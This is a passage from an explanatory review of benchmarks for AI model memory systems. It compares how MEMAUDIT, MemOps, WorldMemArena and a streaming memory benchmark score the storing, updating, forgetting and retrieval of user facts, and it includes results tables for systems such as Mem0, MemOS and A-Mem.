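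Ma and colleagues warn against comparing these counts between the two conditions. The same problem affects their recovery rate, which leaves out every trait not blamed on memory. For A-Mem, that rate falls from 65.5 to 57.1 per cent when the reader has only five entries. As a share of all 1,550 traits, recovery falls by more, from 61.3 to 49.6 per cent.

The memory-failure label is also too broad. It covers 481 traits for the verbatim system, which had kept every word the user said.

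People rechecked 120 of the labels and agreed with 75 per cent of them. On the simpler question of whether the user had revealed the trait, they agreed in 71 of 86 cases. The labels also depended on which model was the judge. GPT-5.4-mini attributed 82.6 per cent of failures to memory and 9.0 per cent to the assistant, while GPT-5.5 attributed 68.7 per cent to memory and 25.1 per cent to the assistant.

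Recovery scores were more consistent across judges. Four other judges all ranked verbatim storage first with the whole store and A-Mem first with the top five. Individual scores can still depend on wording. For one user who wanted firm correction when something was wrong, the judge gave 0 to "high pushback tolerance, wants tighter revisions" and 0.75 to a description beginning "low pushback tolerance", although both came from similar behaviour.

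### Whether every trait needs to be recoverable

A trait can be recoverable from memory without ever affecting what the assistant does. The best reason to count it anyway is that a later task may need it. A test that scored only the help with the train journey in May would have missed that the nut allergy was no longer in memory.

But that reason applies only to traits that could change some later reply, such as a nut allergy or a wish for blunt feedback. Knowing about the student's moment of clarity seems unlikely to help the assistant with any later request. DeMem's rule keeps two histories apart only if they call for different actions, so it would let a system drop that memory. Stored traits that don't affect later replies also compete with useful memories in a search and add up to a personality profile that the user may not want. Ma and colleagues themselves warn about profiling without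 consent.

A fairer score would weight each trait by the chance that a later task needs it, multiplied by the harm if it is missing. Both numbers would be rough estimates. MEMAUDIT avoids them by weighting all traits equally, so it counts failing to reconstruct a school memory as heavily as forgetting a skill.

Ma and colleagues checked whether recovery predicts later behaviour. They gave a model each system's top five memories and collected 10,000 answers on PersonaGym, a test of how well a model speaks and acts like a particular person. The average score out of 5 was 3.88 without memory and between 4.10 and 4.13 with A-Mem, Mem0 or verbatim storage. The systems ranked in the same order as on top-five recovery, but the three with memory scored too close together for their order to mean much, and acting like someone is a different skill from helping them.

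### How MemOps tests changes to a memory

MEMAUDIT's traits stay fixed, so it says little about updating. Hao and colleagues built MemOps around the changes that a conversation should make to a memory. It covers five operations:

- **Remember:** the user states a new fact.
- **Update:** the user replaces or corrects an old one.
- **Forget:** the user withdraws a fact, and the system should keep the others.
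- **Reflect:** the system draws a limited conclusion from several clues.
- **TrajectoryOps:** several of these changes happen in sequence.

Each change has a trace that records the operation, what it applies to, the old and new values, and the user's exact words. For the invented user's change of diet, the trace would contain "update", "user's diet", "eats fish", "vegetarian" and her statement from March. Six kinds of probe then test different parts of the change:

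| Probe | Example for the change of diet |
|---|---|
| OperationTrace | Which message changed the diet, and how? |
| TargetBinding | Whose diet changed, hers or her partner's? |
| StateTransition | What does she eat now, and is the old entry still valid? |
| CandidateDisambiguation | Is she vegetarian, a fish eater or on the vegan diet a friend suggested? |
| OperationApplication | Write the dietary note for a restaurant booking |
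| StateTrajectory | List each version of her diet in order |

MemOps has 2,006 questions about 403 conversations of 24 turns each. These conversations are the 55 per cent of those generated that passed the quality checks. Hao and colleagues ask every question in two settings. In one, the prompt contains only the relevant conversation, about 2,600 tokens long. In the other, they scatter the conversation through about 61,000 tokens of unrelated chat and add statements that resemble the relevant facts but change nothing.

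The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The first row uses the short setting and the others the long one. "Several changes" covers all questions about TrajectoryOps, while "order of changes" covers only the StateTrajectory probe.

| Memory | All | Remember | Forget | Update | Reflect | Several changes | Order of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, relevant text only | 87.9 | 93.4 | 87.2 | 88.6 | 82.3 | 89.0 | 86.6 |
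| GPT-4.1-mini, full history | 79.8 | 83.8 | 78.5 | 82.5 | 81.7 | 72.7 | 46.3 |
| Keyword search, whole sessions | 84.5 | 89.7 | 80.7 | 82.1 | 90.0 | 78.5 | 54.9 |
| Keyword search, single turns | 61.8 | 75.7 | 65.0 | 51.9 | 68.3 | 44.4 | 7.3 |
| MemOS | 78.5 | 86.0 | 77.0 | 80.2 | 76.9 | 72.9 | 43.9 |
| Mem0 | 54.3 | 64.5 | 58.0 | 51.0 | 55.0 | 42.4 | 8.5 |
| Temp-LoRA (memory in the weights) | 16.2 | 19.1 | 10.3 | 25.0 | 12.3 | 17.3 | 1.2 |

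Reconstructing the order of changes was the clearest weakness. Seven language models scored between 74 and 93 per cent on this task when given only the relevant text, and between 21 and 60 per cent when given the full history. With the full history, all seven could still pick the right value from a set of candidates at least 87 per cent of the time. Judging by the scores, only 82 questions tested order, so each figure has a standard error of up to 5.5 points, but the drop is much larger.

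Among the systems that store text, the two that work with short pieces did worst. One searches single turns, so it loses the surrounding conversation that shows what a correction refers to. The other is Mem0, and Hao and colleagues found that its extracted entries often lacked the details and order that the questions required.

Nearly all of the team works for MemTensor, which makes MemOS, so an independent test of MemOS's 24-point overall lead over Mem0 would be useful. However, plain keyword search over whole sessions beat MemOS on every operation, so the benchmark does not simply favour the company's product. The judge, GPT-4o, is another source of uncertainty. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored slightly higher in the long setting than in the short one, which Hao and colleagues attribute partly to unstable judging.

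MemOps also measures how often a forgotten value reappears. Mem0 leaked such values in 13.5 per cent of cases and MemOS in 22.0 per cent, but Mem0 also correctly answered fewer of the questions about forgetting. Its lower leak rate may therefore reflect that it remembers less overall, rather than that it forgets more reliably.

MemOps's traces describe what the user said, and its scores come from the system's replies, so it shows which kind of change a system gets wrong but not always at which stage. If a system can't list the versions of someone's diet, it may have deleted the old ones or its search may have missed them, and only inspecting the store can show which happened.

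### Where two other benchmarks locate the failures

*Streaming Memory Benchmark* gives agents information gradually and separately scores how well they form, manage, retrieve and apply memories. Five memory systems scored near the ceiling on forming memories across three datasets, although their efficiency differed about tenfold. In HaluMem, by contrast, most systems stored less than half of the facts. The weakest stage therefore depends on the test as well as the system.

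The benchmark also compares retrieval with application to detect leaks. If an agent answers correctly much more often than it retrieves the intended evidence, some of its answers probably come from another source. That source isn't always a leak, since a second stored entry can contain the same fact. The study found such gaps after converting existing benchmarks to the gradual format, and built a new dataset, StreamMemBench, to prevent them. An unrelated benchmark with the same name, *StreamMemBench* (2026), uses recordings of daily life and scores whether a system recalls evidence, uses it, learns from feedback and reuses what it learned.

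*WorldMemArena* has 461 tasks, some based on simulated lives and projects and others on records of agents at work. Each session has labels for about ten facts to keep, three updates and two distractors, such as jokes or casual remarks that the system should not store. The table gives percentages for six of the ten memory systems tested:

| | Facts stored | Update score | Distractors rejected | Evidence retrieved | Correct answers |
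|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemGPT | 85.2 | 58.2 | 25.4 | 85.0 | 57.8 |
| A-Mem | 52.5 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 74.2 | 54.6 |
| Embedding search | 86.2 | 59.0 | 28.2 | 73.4 | 51.9 |
| M2A | 86.8 | 56.4 | 23.4 | 64.6 | 50.1 |
| SimpleMem | 78.8 | 53.4 | 24.8 | 48.0 | 42.9 |
| AUGUSTUS | 84.6 | 57.4 | 28.9 | 57.3 | 42.0 |

Across all ten systems, the share of correct answers correlates strongly with the evidence retrieved (about 0.87) but hardly at all with the share of facts stored (about 0.01). Ten systems are a small sample, but the difference supports the paper's conclusion that storing more does not by itself improve answers. It also fits the earlier evidence that retrieval is the most common point of failure when the test is a set of questions.

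The ten systems' update scores, which range from 52.7 to 59.0 per cent, are worse than they look. A system gets full marks for keeping only the new version of a fact and half marks for keeping both, so one that always added the new version and never removed anything would score 50 per cent.

### What stage scores cost

Scoring each stage requires access to the memory store, and preferably to copies from several dates. Without that access, some scores will be missing, as Zep's extraction scores are in HaluMem. WorldMemArena also tested agents built on Codex and OpenClaw, which organise their own memory as they work, but it mainly scored their answers because the separate stages were hard to observe. Memory held in a model's weights has no entries to inspect.

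Access alone may not be enough either. MEMAUDIT's reader had all of Mem-T's store available and still could not process it.

The histories also need labels for what the system should keep, change and ignore. WorldMemArena had two or three people review each task. Labelling takes less work with simulated users, but a tester who uses real conversations has to work out afterwards what mattered in them. Running the tests is also expensive. MEMAUDIT logged about 690 million tokens of GPT-5.4-mini use for five systems, although that total includes repeated and interrupted runs.

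The labels also reflect one idea of what a good memory looks like. WorldMemArena penalises A-Mem for storing only 52.5 per cent of the listed facts, yet A-Mem gave the second-highest share of correct answers among the ten systems. A system that keeps every transcript rejects few distractors, but this does no harm if its search never returns them. In MemOps, a question about the order of changes rewards a system for keeping old values, which a user who cares about privacy may want erased. An end-to-end score depends only on whether the result was good, so the designer is free to choose any of these approaches.
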